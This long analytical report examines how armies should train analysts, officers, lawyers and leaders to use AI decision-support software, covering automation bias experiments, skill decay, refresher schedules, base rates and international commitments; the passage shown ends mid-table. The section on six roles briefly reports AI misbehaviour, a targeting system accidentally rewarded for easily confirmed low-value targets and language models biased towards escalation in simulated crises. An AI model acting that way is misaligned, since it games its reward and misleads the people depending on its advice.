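Commanders have always relied on advice, and a good chief of staff isn't thought to harm a general's character. One difference between a human adviser and AI is that the human gains practice from the work. A major who drafts options today has to think about the families living nearby, and in ten years he may be the one who decides. If software drafts the options and the major only forwards them, the army could have a general with good judgement and nobody able to replace him.

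AI could also help officers exercise judgement. If the software gathers the data, officers have more attention left for deciding whether to strike at all. A collateral-damage estimate on the screen might also remind a tired officer of people he would have forgotten. Units could give better feedback, too, by replaying old cases with known outcomes to show an officer where his judgement went wrong. In the Wharton experiments with a chatbot, people who had both money at stake and immediate feedback rejected more of its wrong answers.

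When automation frees people's attention, the benefit depends on how they use it. Cockpit automation was meant to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight, but their minds wandered from the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5 per cent when it wasn't.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that AI can have opposite effects on different people. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a pattern in their practice records linked to AI use. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users on the rosters for two elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached one of those contests, those who had shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. The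 study proposes that some people use AI alongside practice while others use it instead of practice, and that contests without AI select the first group. These are correlations among programmers, and people who qualify for elite contests are unusual.

None of this measures moral judgement. Ringquist and Thompson offer no data on officers, and it is hard to see how anyone could score practical wisdom. But their argument implies that officers who have worked for a year with a system that is nearly always right would raise fewer relevant moral concerns when they face a new case without it. An army could test this. Until one does, the fear that relying on AI erodes moral judgement is reasonable but unconfirmed. An army needn't wait for the result before holding planning exercises without AI, because they are useful for other reasons.

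### Choosing what to keep

No army can keep every skill that software takes over, and some are not worth keeping. For example, nobody needs to stay good at moving detections by hand from one system to another. A skill is worth keeping if people need it to notice wrong advice or to work when the system is down.

Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, compares the second case to map-reading, which armies kept teaching after GPS arrived. AI decision support needs a network, data, computing power and electricity, and she points out that an enemy will attack these first. Map-reading is mostly a backup for such an attack. Recognising a launcher matters more, because the analyst needs that skill not only when the network fails but also every day, to judge whether a label is right.

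The research on pilots suggests giving priority to mental skills, such as tracking a changing situation or working out why two sources disagree, because these fade sooner than skill with the controls. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect that programmers who supervise AI will need to read code and find errors more than they need to remember exact commands. Trainees may still need to practise writing as well as checking, because the programmers who were best at finding errors learned by writing code and making mistakes. A staff officer may likewise have to write several bad plans before he can recognise one.

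### Practising before AI and without it

People new to a task should first reach a set standard without AI. A standard is better than a fixed number of days because trainees learn at different speeds. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on aircraft handling assumes pilots mastered it at the start, and may no longer apply if airlines reduce that training. Trainees work more slowly and finish less during early unaided practice, but it gives the unit a score from before the AI arrived, which the Polish researchers had and Casner's team did not.

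After that, people need regular practice without the system. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them a simulator. She wrote that a simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but that fast reactions require a realistic one. For analysts, recorded imagery with known answers makes a cheap and fairly realistic simulator. Using it also means the unit doesn't have to withhold useful software during a live operation, where mistakes could kill someone.

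An exercise that repeats the same three faults will mostly teach people those faults. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for finding out what is wrong, because unforeseen failures can't be simulated. Exercise staff should therefore change the problem each time, and sometimes include one they haven't used before. For headquarters, Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn the standard planning processes both with and without AI, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call for a fallback that doesn't depend on computers.

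The staff also have to make sure that people work unaided. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Those were paid volunteers at home, and soldiers under supervision may behave better, but an instructor shouldn't rely on an instruction alone to keep them from using a chatbot. Some people will welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

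A unit can measure how often people need a refresher. It brings everyone up to standard, then tests different groups after different lengths of time without unaided practice. Each person should take only one test, because the test is itself practice and would inflate later results. The unit then has to hold the refresher before too many people drop below the standard.

### A schedule for one image analyst

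Suppose a unit has 60 analysts who use software like Maven, and requires them to identify at least 80 per cent of vehicles correctly without the software. All 60 train and then take a test of 100 images. The unit then divides them at random into three groups of 20 and tests one group after two months, another after four and the third after six. The figures are invented.

| Time without unaided practice | Average score | Analysts below 80 per cent |
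|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 of 60 |
| Two months | 87% | 1 of 20 |
| Four months | 82% | 8 of 20 |
| Six months | 74% | 15 of 20 |

A commander who will tolerate only one analyst in 20 below the standard has to hold the refresher every two months. Judged by the average alone, it could wait four months, but by then two analysts in five would be below the standard. The two-month interval is a rough estimate, because one failure in a group of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter. The unit should keep recording failures as more people take the test. While the experiment runs, it should also keep the four-month and six-month groups away from decisions where a wrong label could lead to deaths.

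The unit tests skill with the controls separately and finds that it has hardly changed after six months, so once a year is enough for that. A new analyst who joins the unit then gets this schedule:

| When | What she does | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Labels recorded images and learns the right answer after each one | Off |
| Week 7 | Takes the 100-image test and needs 85 per cent to start live work | Off |
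| From week 8 | Works on live feeds | On |
| Every week | Spends 15 minutes searching ten recorded frames, and writes down the reason for each label | Off |
| Every two months | Spends half a day on recorded images, ending with a new test | Off |
| Once a year | Spends a day in an exercise with the network down, using a paper map and radio reports | Off |

The standard is 80 per cent, but she needs 85 in week 7 because the unit's analysts lose an average of three points in two months. If she fails a later test, she gets more practice and an earlier retest. Some of the weekly frames contain nothing and some contain a vehicle in an unlikely place, so she has to search the whole picture. Her written reasons let an instructor see whether she identified the launcher or guessed.

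The weekly sessions take about 12 hours over 48 working weeks, the six half-days take 24, and the exercise takes eight. The total is 44 hours, or five and a half working days a year, which a commander short of analysts may find a lot. He may be able to reduce it later. The unit measured the decline in people who had no unaided practice, and 15 minutes a week could slow that decline enough for the half-days to be less frequent. The two-monthly test scores will show whether it does. He should be slower to cut the training if the enemy has just introduced a new launcher, because none of the old images contain it.

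Good scores on this schedule would show that she can still identify a launcher. But when the AI is off, she knows she has to search the picture herself, so the scores can't show whether she still searches it when a yellow box is already on the screen.

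## Deciding who must learn what

An image analyst must still be able to recognise a launcher without help, among other skills. The lawyer and the commander who act on her label need different skills, so a course that gives all three the same lecture on AI will probably leave each without some of the skills they need.

A course designer can work backwards from the decision by asking what the person decides, how AI advice could make that decision go wrong, and what the person would have to do to prevent that. The last answer is the training requirement, and an instructor has to be able to observe it. "Understands automation bias" doesn't qualify, because people can know what to do and still not do it. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator knew that they should look for other signs of fire, and wrote as much afterwards.

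In an invented requirement, a targeting officer receives 40 nominated targets from the current version of the software, eight of them wrong. To pass, she must reject at least six of the eight wrong targets and no more than three of the 32 right ones, working at the pace of an ordinary shift. Her commander should choose the numbers. The requirement specifies the version because a new model makes different mistakes, and the pace because an officer with enough time could check everything. The limit on rejecting right targets stops her from passing by rejecting everything.

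Some errors come from working conditions that training can't change. In a statement for UN discussions in June 2026, Bode (2026) described "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. Training may help people use their attention better, but it can't give a lawyer ten more minutes or access to the original video. If an analysis of errors reveals such a shortage, the course designer should report it to whoever sets the working conditions instead of writing a lesson about it.

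### Six roles and their errors

The table below covers six roles. It includes both errors people make with AI advice and ways the AI itself may fail. Several of the AI failures come from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who write that researchers have observed them in experiments with advanced AI models and that they could plausibly affect military systems. This is weaker than evidence from the field.

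| Role | Decision | Likely error | Skill the course must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or image analyst | What an object is, and whether the image contains anything else | Confirms a wrong label, misses a vehicle without a box, or accepts a picture that the enemy has faked | Identifies vehicles without the label, searches outside the boxes and compares a second sensor |
| Targeting officer | Which targets to nominate, and how to strike them | Assumes that the top of the list holds the most valuable targets | Reads the sources behind an entry and works out what the list has left out |
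| Legal adviser | Whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm proportionate | Accepts an estimate of civilian harm that is too low | Finds out what data the estimate uses and how old they are, and makes a rough estimate of her own |
| Commander | Whether to approve, refuse or wait | Assumes that the staff checked what they only passed on, or rejects sound advice after one visible mistake | Asks who looked at the source and what would prove the advice wrong, and knows the system's record |
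| Staff planner | Which courses of action the commander sees | Corrects the details of a generated plan without questioning its premise | Drafts his own options before opening the software |
| Senior political decision-maker | Whether to use force or escalate | Treats a forecast of the enemy's intentions as a fact | Asks which claims came from AI, and has someone argue for another explanation |

The error that the targeting officer has to catch is the hardest to see on the screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how developers can accidentally reward a system for the wrong thing, so that it favours low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Every target the system lists could be a real enemy vehicle, so an officer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Only someone who asked where the headquarters and air defences were would notice the problem.

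An AI system rewarded for following existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics, and planners trained in the same doctrine may find its plans reassuring. Planners need practice against opponents who use such tactics, which a course on how language models work won't give them.

Senior politicians are furthest from the software. They usually receive a briefing and may not know which parts of it came from a model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. A minister needs the habit of asking how her advisers reached the option in front of her and which milder options they dropped, but has little use for lessons in writing prompts.

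At least two other groups need training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the technical staff who maintain the systems, who are often the first to know that a model or a data feed has changed. The other group is people who receive AI-assisted reports but don't use AI themselves, like the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship. They can't check the model's answer, but they can learn to ask for the original manifest before sending a boarding party.

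Not all 100,000 of Maven's users need the full course. A clerk who uses it to file situation reports probably needs only an hour or two of training, provided that the unit retrains him before he moves to a targeting cell. The training standard should depend on the decisions a person makes with the system, since rank and having an account are poor guides to what that person needs to learn.

### What states have promised

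Three international texts and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 bear on this training. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates from November 2023, according to AGORA's unofficial copy. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, produced its *Pathways to Action* in 2026.

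| Text | Does it cover decision support? | Whom it would train | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, provision G | Yes | People who use military AI or approve its use | A political commitment by the states that endorse it |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | No, only lethal autonomous weapons | Operators and the chain of command | None; the experts agreed a later, non-binding text in September 2026 |
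| REAIM, paragraph 13 | Yes, by name | Operators and the chain of command | None; an invitation to states, industry and others |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Nobody who only uses decision support | Internal Pentagon policy |

Provision G of the declaration is the most direct commitment to train people against automation bias. It says personnel should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The verb throughout is "should", but the endorsing states do undertake to implement the measures and to release appropriate information about how they have done so. A parliament whose government has endorsed the declaration could therefore reasonably ask to see the training syllabus.

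Neither the declaration nor the REAIM text lists its endorsers, so anyone who wants to hold a government to either one should first check that the government endorsed it.

Provision G also leaves some people out. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship had neither used the chatbot nor approved its use, so a state could have trained everyone the provision mentions without training them. REAIM's wording would cover more of them because it includes the chain of command, but a legal adviser who only advises a commander could fall outside it. The UN experts faced a related problem. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair explained in September 2026 that one change of wording was meant to cover people who control a system but may not belong to the broader chain of command.

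### The UN text and its uncertain force

The experts' draft of December 2025 is more detailed than the declaration. Under it, states should provide "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and the chain of command. They should train personnel to understand the weapon's autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use", which suggests training for a particular system and place. Under a separate clause, they should implement "measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias."

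The declaration treats training as the remedy for automation bias. The draft leaves the remedy open, so a state could comply with the draft by redesigning the screen or slowing the pace of decisions. The experiments described earlier favour the draft's approach, since people who knew that an aid could be wrong still followed its advice.

However, the draft applies only to autonomous weapons, which limits its use. In the September talks, the chair said that the test was what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon that could fire by itself would therefore count as autonomous even if its makers intended a person to approve each shot, but software that only recommends targets would not.

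The draft is also out of date. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair, Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (automatic transcript). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text before its adoption. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations.

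Human Rights Watch doesn't mention training or automation bias among the cuts, and another United Nations transcript records a delegate at the final session supporting the automation-bias provision. This is some reason to think the provision survived, but the same delegate also supported the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, which were cut. Anyone citing the UN as authority for a course should take the wording from the adopted report, not the December draft.

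The report is a non-binding text agreed by the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts meet, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards. In November, a review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A treaty duty to train people is therefore unlikely before late 2028, and on the present scope it would cover autonomous weapons but not most of the software in this field.

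*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already implicitly requires human control and judgement. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that it does. The United States regards control and judgement as useful guidance for complying with the law, but not as a legal requirement. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

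This affects how a commander should budget for training. If Austria is right, an army whose officers approve whatever the software recommends may already be breaking the law, and training is one way to stop. On the American view, the same training is good practice that a busy army could postpone. But even "good faith" judgement presumably involves some judging, so an officer who clicks "accept" without looking would have trouble meeting either standard.

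### The remaining two texts

REAIM's text has the least legal force but is the most useful to a trainer. It calls for "a structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use", which a unit can schedule and an inspector can verify. It also calls for armed forces to involve relevant personnel in developing and testing AI systems, as the US Army did at Scarlet Dragon. Its paragraph on decision support lists training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how far people are involved. On that reasoning, a commander whose crew is tired or untrained should use the system differently, for example by taking on fewer targets.

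Directive 3000.09, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe as current policy, binds the Pentagon more firmly than any of the international texts. But it does not cover decision support, so its rules don't protect anyone from a badly trained Maven user. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose an update that would make a named individual accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and would require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They would separately update the Pentagon's training rules so that operators, commanders and technical staff know how the systems fail.

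Awareness is a modest goal, for the reason the pilots illustrated. Requiring careful review at every stage is more ambitious, but it may be impossible at the pace Army leaders want, which would leave a small targeting cell little more than a minute per decision. Even with training, an army that required such review would have to accept fewer targets or hire more reviewers.

None of the international texts mentions the rejection of correct AI advice or the loss of skill. A state could fulfil every training clause in them while teaching its officers to distrust all software and letting its analysts forget how to read an image. A designer who copies the clauses into a syllabus will therefore have to add both subjects.

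### What the courses offer

The Pentagon's 2020 AI Education Strategy sorts people into six groups: those who lead AI, drive it, create it, embed it, facilitate it or employ it as end users. This is sensible for planning across a whole department, because a programmer and a general need different lessons. But it groups people by their relation to the technology, while the errors they make with AI depend on the decision they are making. Image analysts, targeting officers, legal advisers and staff planners would presumably all count as end users, and a single course for all of them could cover little beyond what their jobs have in common.

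The department's training combines open online courses, live virtual sessions in small groups, virtual classrooms and a final project on the job. Only the project clearly involves people's own work, and how well it prepares them depends on the task. A targeting officer who spends it finding errors in Maven's recommendations is practising for her own decisions. Writing a proposal for using AI in her office would be useful, but it would not make her better prepared to reject a bad target.

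West Point teaches officers about AI at the start of their careers, years before most of them will approve a strike. The sergeants and majors who use AI systems today either graduated before this teaching began or never attended an academy.

Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The ministry expects AI to help commanders make decisions, but it acknowledges the risk of errors and biases and insists on human involvement because AI's role is to assist human judgement. The Air Self-Defense Force has stressed "literacy education", and researchers at the Maritime Self-Defense Force's staff college have called for more people versed in AI analysis. These statements concern general knowledge and staffing, and a person who is literate in AI may still not know how often a particular system confuses a fishing boat with a patrol craft.

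Even general courses on AI are scarce for political leaders. Stanford University runs an AI boot camp for congressional staff, but they advise members of Congress, who vote on military policy and don't decide whether to strike. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, participants act as American and Chinese leaders and decide how their states should use AI. The game could teach leaders a lot about strategy, but they would also need to practise on a briefing that contains a wrong AI assessment. Senior people have little time for courses, so a half-hour exercise in a crisis rehearsal they already attend may be more realistic than a separate programme.

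General AI literacy courses are cheap enough to give to the 1.3 million people who have used GenAI.mil, and they remain useful when the Pentagon replaces one model with another. Whether they improve decisions depends on what they teach. They become a problem when an army counts them as preparation for a specific system. Knack, Carter and Babuta reported in 2022 that intelligence analysts judge a model's output partly by their experience of its past performance. A new user has no such experience, and a general lecture on AI can't supply it. Unless the unit arranges practice on cases with known answers, the user will gain that experience on live targets and may never learn which of his decisions were wrong.

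Everyone could reasonably take the general course, while anyone whose decisions could lead to deaths would also have to practise on the actual system before being cleared to use it. The hypothetical targeting officer might spend an hour learning how such models fail and two days working through recorded cases from her own theatre in the current version of the software.

Those two days would lose some of their value at the next update. The UN experts' draft provides for a legal review whenever a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, but not for retraining the people who use the weapon. An army could tie retraining to legal review, for decision-support systems as well as weapons, so that analysts would spend another morning on the recorded cases after any update large enough to need a review.

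## Teaching people when the system is likely to be wrong

The hypothetical targeting officer had an hour of teaching on how models fail, then two days of recorded cases. Most armies would find it cheaper to reverse those proportions, because one lecturer can teach 500 people at once. But the experiments suggest that people who have only heard about a system's errors usually don't behave like people who have encountered them, although a good warning does help with some errors.

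### Warning people about the bias

The easiest lesson to teach is that people will probably rely on the system too much. Aviation Today reported in 2000 that Linda Skitka considered pointing out potential errors during training the most immediate step. She had tried it in a flight simulator. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) gives the main result, and Skitka's report to NASA has the numbers for what appears to be the same experiment.

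The experiment that compared 144 students working alone or in pairs also varied what they heard beforehand. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they must check every one. A third group also had to check every instruction, but the experimenters explained to them that people tend to over-rely on such aids, which leads to errors of omission and commission. As in the earlier experiment, all the students knew that the aid could be wrong, and it then gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

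| What the students heard | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 (43%) |

Students who heard the explanation made about a third fewer errors of commission than those given the ordinary instructions. According to Skitka's report, they also did better than those who were only ordered to check, which would mean that the explanation helped more than the order alone. This second difference is less certain, because each group had 32 individuals or pairs, and with results this spread out, a gap of 0.72 could easily be chance.

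The warning made no significant difference to errors of omission, and students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. This may be because a person can doubt a wrong instruction when it appears, but can notice a missing one only by watching the gauges the whole time, including the long stretches when the aid is working. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen didn't reduce either kind of error.

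The published results don't include how often students rejected correct instructions, so the warned group may have become more suspicious as well as more careful. The students also began flying soon after their briefing, whereas soldiers may not encounter an error until months after a similar warning.

Mosier (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, gave professional pilots explicit training about automation bias and on-screen prompts to verify, and found no effect of either. The crews' performance depended mostly on how well they had flown a control leg and on how important the event was. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but a trainer with experienced operators should expect less from a warning than the student results suggest.

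After a false engine-fire alert, pilots in Mosier's experiments also tended to remember other signs of fire that had never appeared, a problem known as phantom memory. An instructor who asks trainees afterwards what they checked may therefore get sincere but wrong answers, and would do better to replay the recording of the session.

### Letting trainees meet failures

The alternative is to let the system fail during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with warning people that the system can fail. They had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

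All participants first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. During this training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the participants but gave the other half no alarm for two of the ten faults.

People may not realise they have missed a fault that set off no alarm, and without feedback they might learn nothing from the failure. The experimenters therefore had participants write down every fault they noticed, and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

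In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from their training.

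An army can't rely on people learning from the system's first miss, because the launcher it misses may fire. People may also never find out that the system missed something. In the simulator, a missed fault soon pushed the cabin's air out of its normal range, but a vehicle that the software misses may drive away unnoticed.

The training did not reduce errors of commission. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 per cent of participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Four-fifths of these people had checked too few readings to prove the aid wrong. The rest had checked every reading they needed and followed the aid anyway. Participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it.

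In an earlier experiment by members of the same laboratory, also with 24 people, the aid instead raised every alarm in training but sometimes gave a false diagnosis. Afterwards, people who had experienced false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it might fail. But they looked around no more than the others when no alarm was sounding. The researchers claimed that this training reduced complacency but conceded that it might not eliminate it.

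Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function that failed and go on trusting the rest. This is sensible, since a detector that misses vehicles may still correctly label the ones it finds. But a course in which the software only mislabels trucks won't prepare trainees for trucks it fails to detect. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function.

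These experiments were small. The group that experienced missed alarms had 11 people in the final analysis, so its 18 per cent is two people. A gap as wide as 80 to 18 is unlikely to be chance, but its true size is uncertain. Participants who had experienced missed alarms also did more checking during quiet periods, calling up about 19 readings a minute compared with about 14 for the others. A targeting cell would have to make time for this extra checking.

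*Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 2016) used a similar task with 45 people but tested them a week after training, which is closer to how armies train. One group trained with a system that never failed, another with one that missed faults, and a third with one that misdiagnosed them. In the test, everyone met both kinds of failure. Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults, and people who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The groups trusted the system to different degrees at the end of training, but these differences disappeared during the test. Training on one kind of failure may therefore give no protection against another, and a change in trust at the end of a course may not last.

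Practising with the system switched off is no substitute for training on its errors either. In another simulated control task, people's accuracy fell much more when their aid was wrong than when it suddenly disappeared.

Failures also change people's trust and behaviour more than correct advice does. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this in *Misuse of automation*, where they varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report a similar imbalance in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Showing people failures is therefore an efficient way to teach, but a risky one, because trainees who spend a day watching the software make mistakes may leave with the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

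Exercises may be the only way to teach people about rare errors. Slides published by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, describe a failure that affects 0.1 per cent of users and that the typical user never encounters. Nearly all users would see the system work for years, and would need an exercise to learn what it looks like when it fails.

### General courses on AI

AI literacy courses usually explain how a model learns from data, what its accuracy figures mean and why it makes mistakes. The best test of whether this teaching protects people comes from medicine. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model. All had taken about 20 hours of AI training, far more than most soldiers will get. For half of the physicians, the model's advice contained planted errors in three of the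 six cases. They scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for the others.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show how much the training helped, because the researchers randomly assigned the errors rather than the training and had no group of untrained physicians. Untrained physicians might have scored 60 per cent on the flawed cases, or the same as the trained ones. The trial also compared physicians who got wrong advice with physicians who got right advice, so part of the gap in scores comes from the help that right advice gave the second group.

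A short course could even do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which people with only a little familiarity with a technology became overconfident about what it could do. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's curve, though neither finding comes from testing a course. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for how well users understand a system.

People need to understand quite specifically when the system is likely to be wrong. In the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. A warning about pale vehicles against a bright sky would have been far more useful than a lecture on training data. It might not have saved this driver, though, because he was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

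Some armed forces teach with fiction. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned stories about future threats, including one in which over-eager commanders experimenting with AI break the rules of war. A story may be easier to remember than a list of error rates. But readers don't make the decision themselves or find out that they got it wrong, and those are the parts of failure training that seem to matter.

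### Training against biases in general

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has tried to improve judgement more broadly by funding computer games that teach analysts about biases such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. Players make decisions, learn how biased they were and try again. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) compared the games with training videos on the same biases. The games reduced players' scores on tests of bias by about 32 per cent immediately afterwards and by about 24 per cent two or three months later. The videos reduced scores by about 19 per cent both times.

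These are good results for a single session, and they probably lasted longer than the effects of many courses do. But the tests measured the same biases the games covered, and the participants were volunteers rather than working analysts. Trainers would want to know whether players also make better decisions when nobody has mentioned bias.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) found some evidence that they do. They gave 290 graduate students one of the games either before or after a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students didn't know the case was connected to the training. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the worse solution, the one that confirmed their initial hypothesis.

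No software gave advice in the case, so we don't yet know whether the games reduce automation bias. They should help most when the two biases occur together, as with the captain who asked a chatbot only for evidence of a river crossing. They seem less likely to help an analyst who overlooks a vehicle because it has no box, since he has no hypothesis to question.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

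According to the abstract of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The review attributes both to how people divide their attention, which would explain why knowing about the problem isn't enough to solve it.

The evidence supports the view that training can't eliminate automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, students who had heard the full explanation still obeyed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Bahner's participants had hours of training and a warning, but three-quarters of them ordered the wrong repair. Mosier's professionals didn't improve measurably. An army can't rely on a course alone to stop people from acting on wrong recommendations.

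The sentence is too strong if it means that training makes no difference. If a short briefing cut the error rate from 64 per cent to 43, it would prevent 21 errors in every 100 pieces of wrong advice. Experiencing missed alarms in training reduced omissions at the first failure by much more. Neither result contradicts the attentional account. Someone who has seen the detector miss a vehicle has a reason to pay more attention to the rest of the picture, and may feel that reason more strongly than someone who has only heard that detectors are imperfect.

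"Simple practice" with a system that works gives people more evidence that they needn't check it, so ten more hours could make them worse at catching its errors. Practice with failures and feedback is different, so a syllabus that promises "40 hours on the system" should specify how often the system will be wrong during those hours.

Later research gives little reason to change the earlier conclusion. Sauer and colleagues found that exposure to failures had narrow effects, and the physicians' trial suggests that people with AI training still follow wrong advice from a modern language model. None of these experiments tested soldiers, and the difference between West Point cadets and civilians can't be confidently attributed to training. A trainer could reasonably begin with a short warning, spend most of the time on failures of every type, and use general AI courses as background. Debiasing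 games look most promising for people who write assessments.

### How often an alert is right

Trainees also need to know that an unchanged system can be reliable in one area and mostly wrong in another. This happens because the base rate, the share of objects that really are targets, differs between areas.

Suppose a detector raises an alert for 95 per cent of real targets (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95 per cent of everything else (its specificity). The share of its alerts that are right depends on how common targets are, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent. Suppose the detector examines 10,000 objects in each of three areas.

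| How common targets are | Real targets | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

In the last area, the detector finds 95 of the 100 targets. But there are also 9,900 harmless objects, and it raises a false alert for 5 per cent of them, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are right. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alerts that are right is

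sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

Counting objects is probably the better way to teach it, since a trainee who forgets the formula can still draw up the table.

An analyst who has spent three months watching an armoured column may rightly come to trust the detector. If she then moves to a farming district where one vehicle in 100 is military, five alerts in six will be false. This can happen without a software update or bad weather to alert her to the change.

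A contractor could truthfully call the detector "95 per cent accurate" in all three areas, because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly in each. But a detector that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate in the farming district. Before deploying with such a system, an officer should ask what share of its alerts would be right at the base rate he expects.

A careful human check helps a great deal, though perhaps less than people assume. Suppose an analyst judges each object without being influenced by the alert, and is right nine times in ten. If 1 object in 20 is a target, she confirms about 428 real targets and 48 false ones, so 90 per cent of her confirmations are correct. If 1 in 100 is a target, she confirms about 86 real targets and 50 false ones, so more than a third of the confirmed targets are harmless objects, even though the detector and the analyst are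 both accurate. The true share would often be higher, because a shadow that caused a false alert may also mislead her.

Trainees who learn that 84 per cent of alerts are false may start ignoring them, which the slides from the National Academies call the "cry wolf" effect. In the farming district, that would mean disregarding 95 of the 100 real targets. An alert there raises the chance that an object is a target from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, which is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to justify firing.

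Analysts can also use base rates to decide when to search for targets the detector missed. In the first area, 250 of the 5,000 objects it leaves unmarked are targets, or one in 20. In the farming district, five of the 9,410 unmarked objects are targets, or about one in 1,900. An analyst with spare time should therefore search outside the boxes when targets are common and check the boxes when targets are rare.

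Nobody knows the base rate exactly, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity may change with the terrain, so a unit can work with a high and a low estimate. It should also check how many of its training images contain a target. If half of them do, trainees will learn from experience that alerts are nearly always right, whatever they are taught about base rates. None of the training experiments above tested whether teaching this arithmetic improves decisions, so it should only supplement practice on cases.

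### A one-day lesson for image analysts

Suppose a unit has 12 analysts who can already identify vehicles without the software. The instructor has test results for the current version and 120 recorded images with known answers. The times and numbers are invented.

| Session | What the analysts do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hear how errors of omission and commission happen, with an example of each from their own system | 30 minutes |
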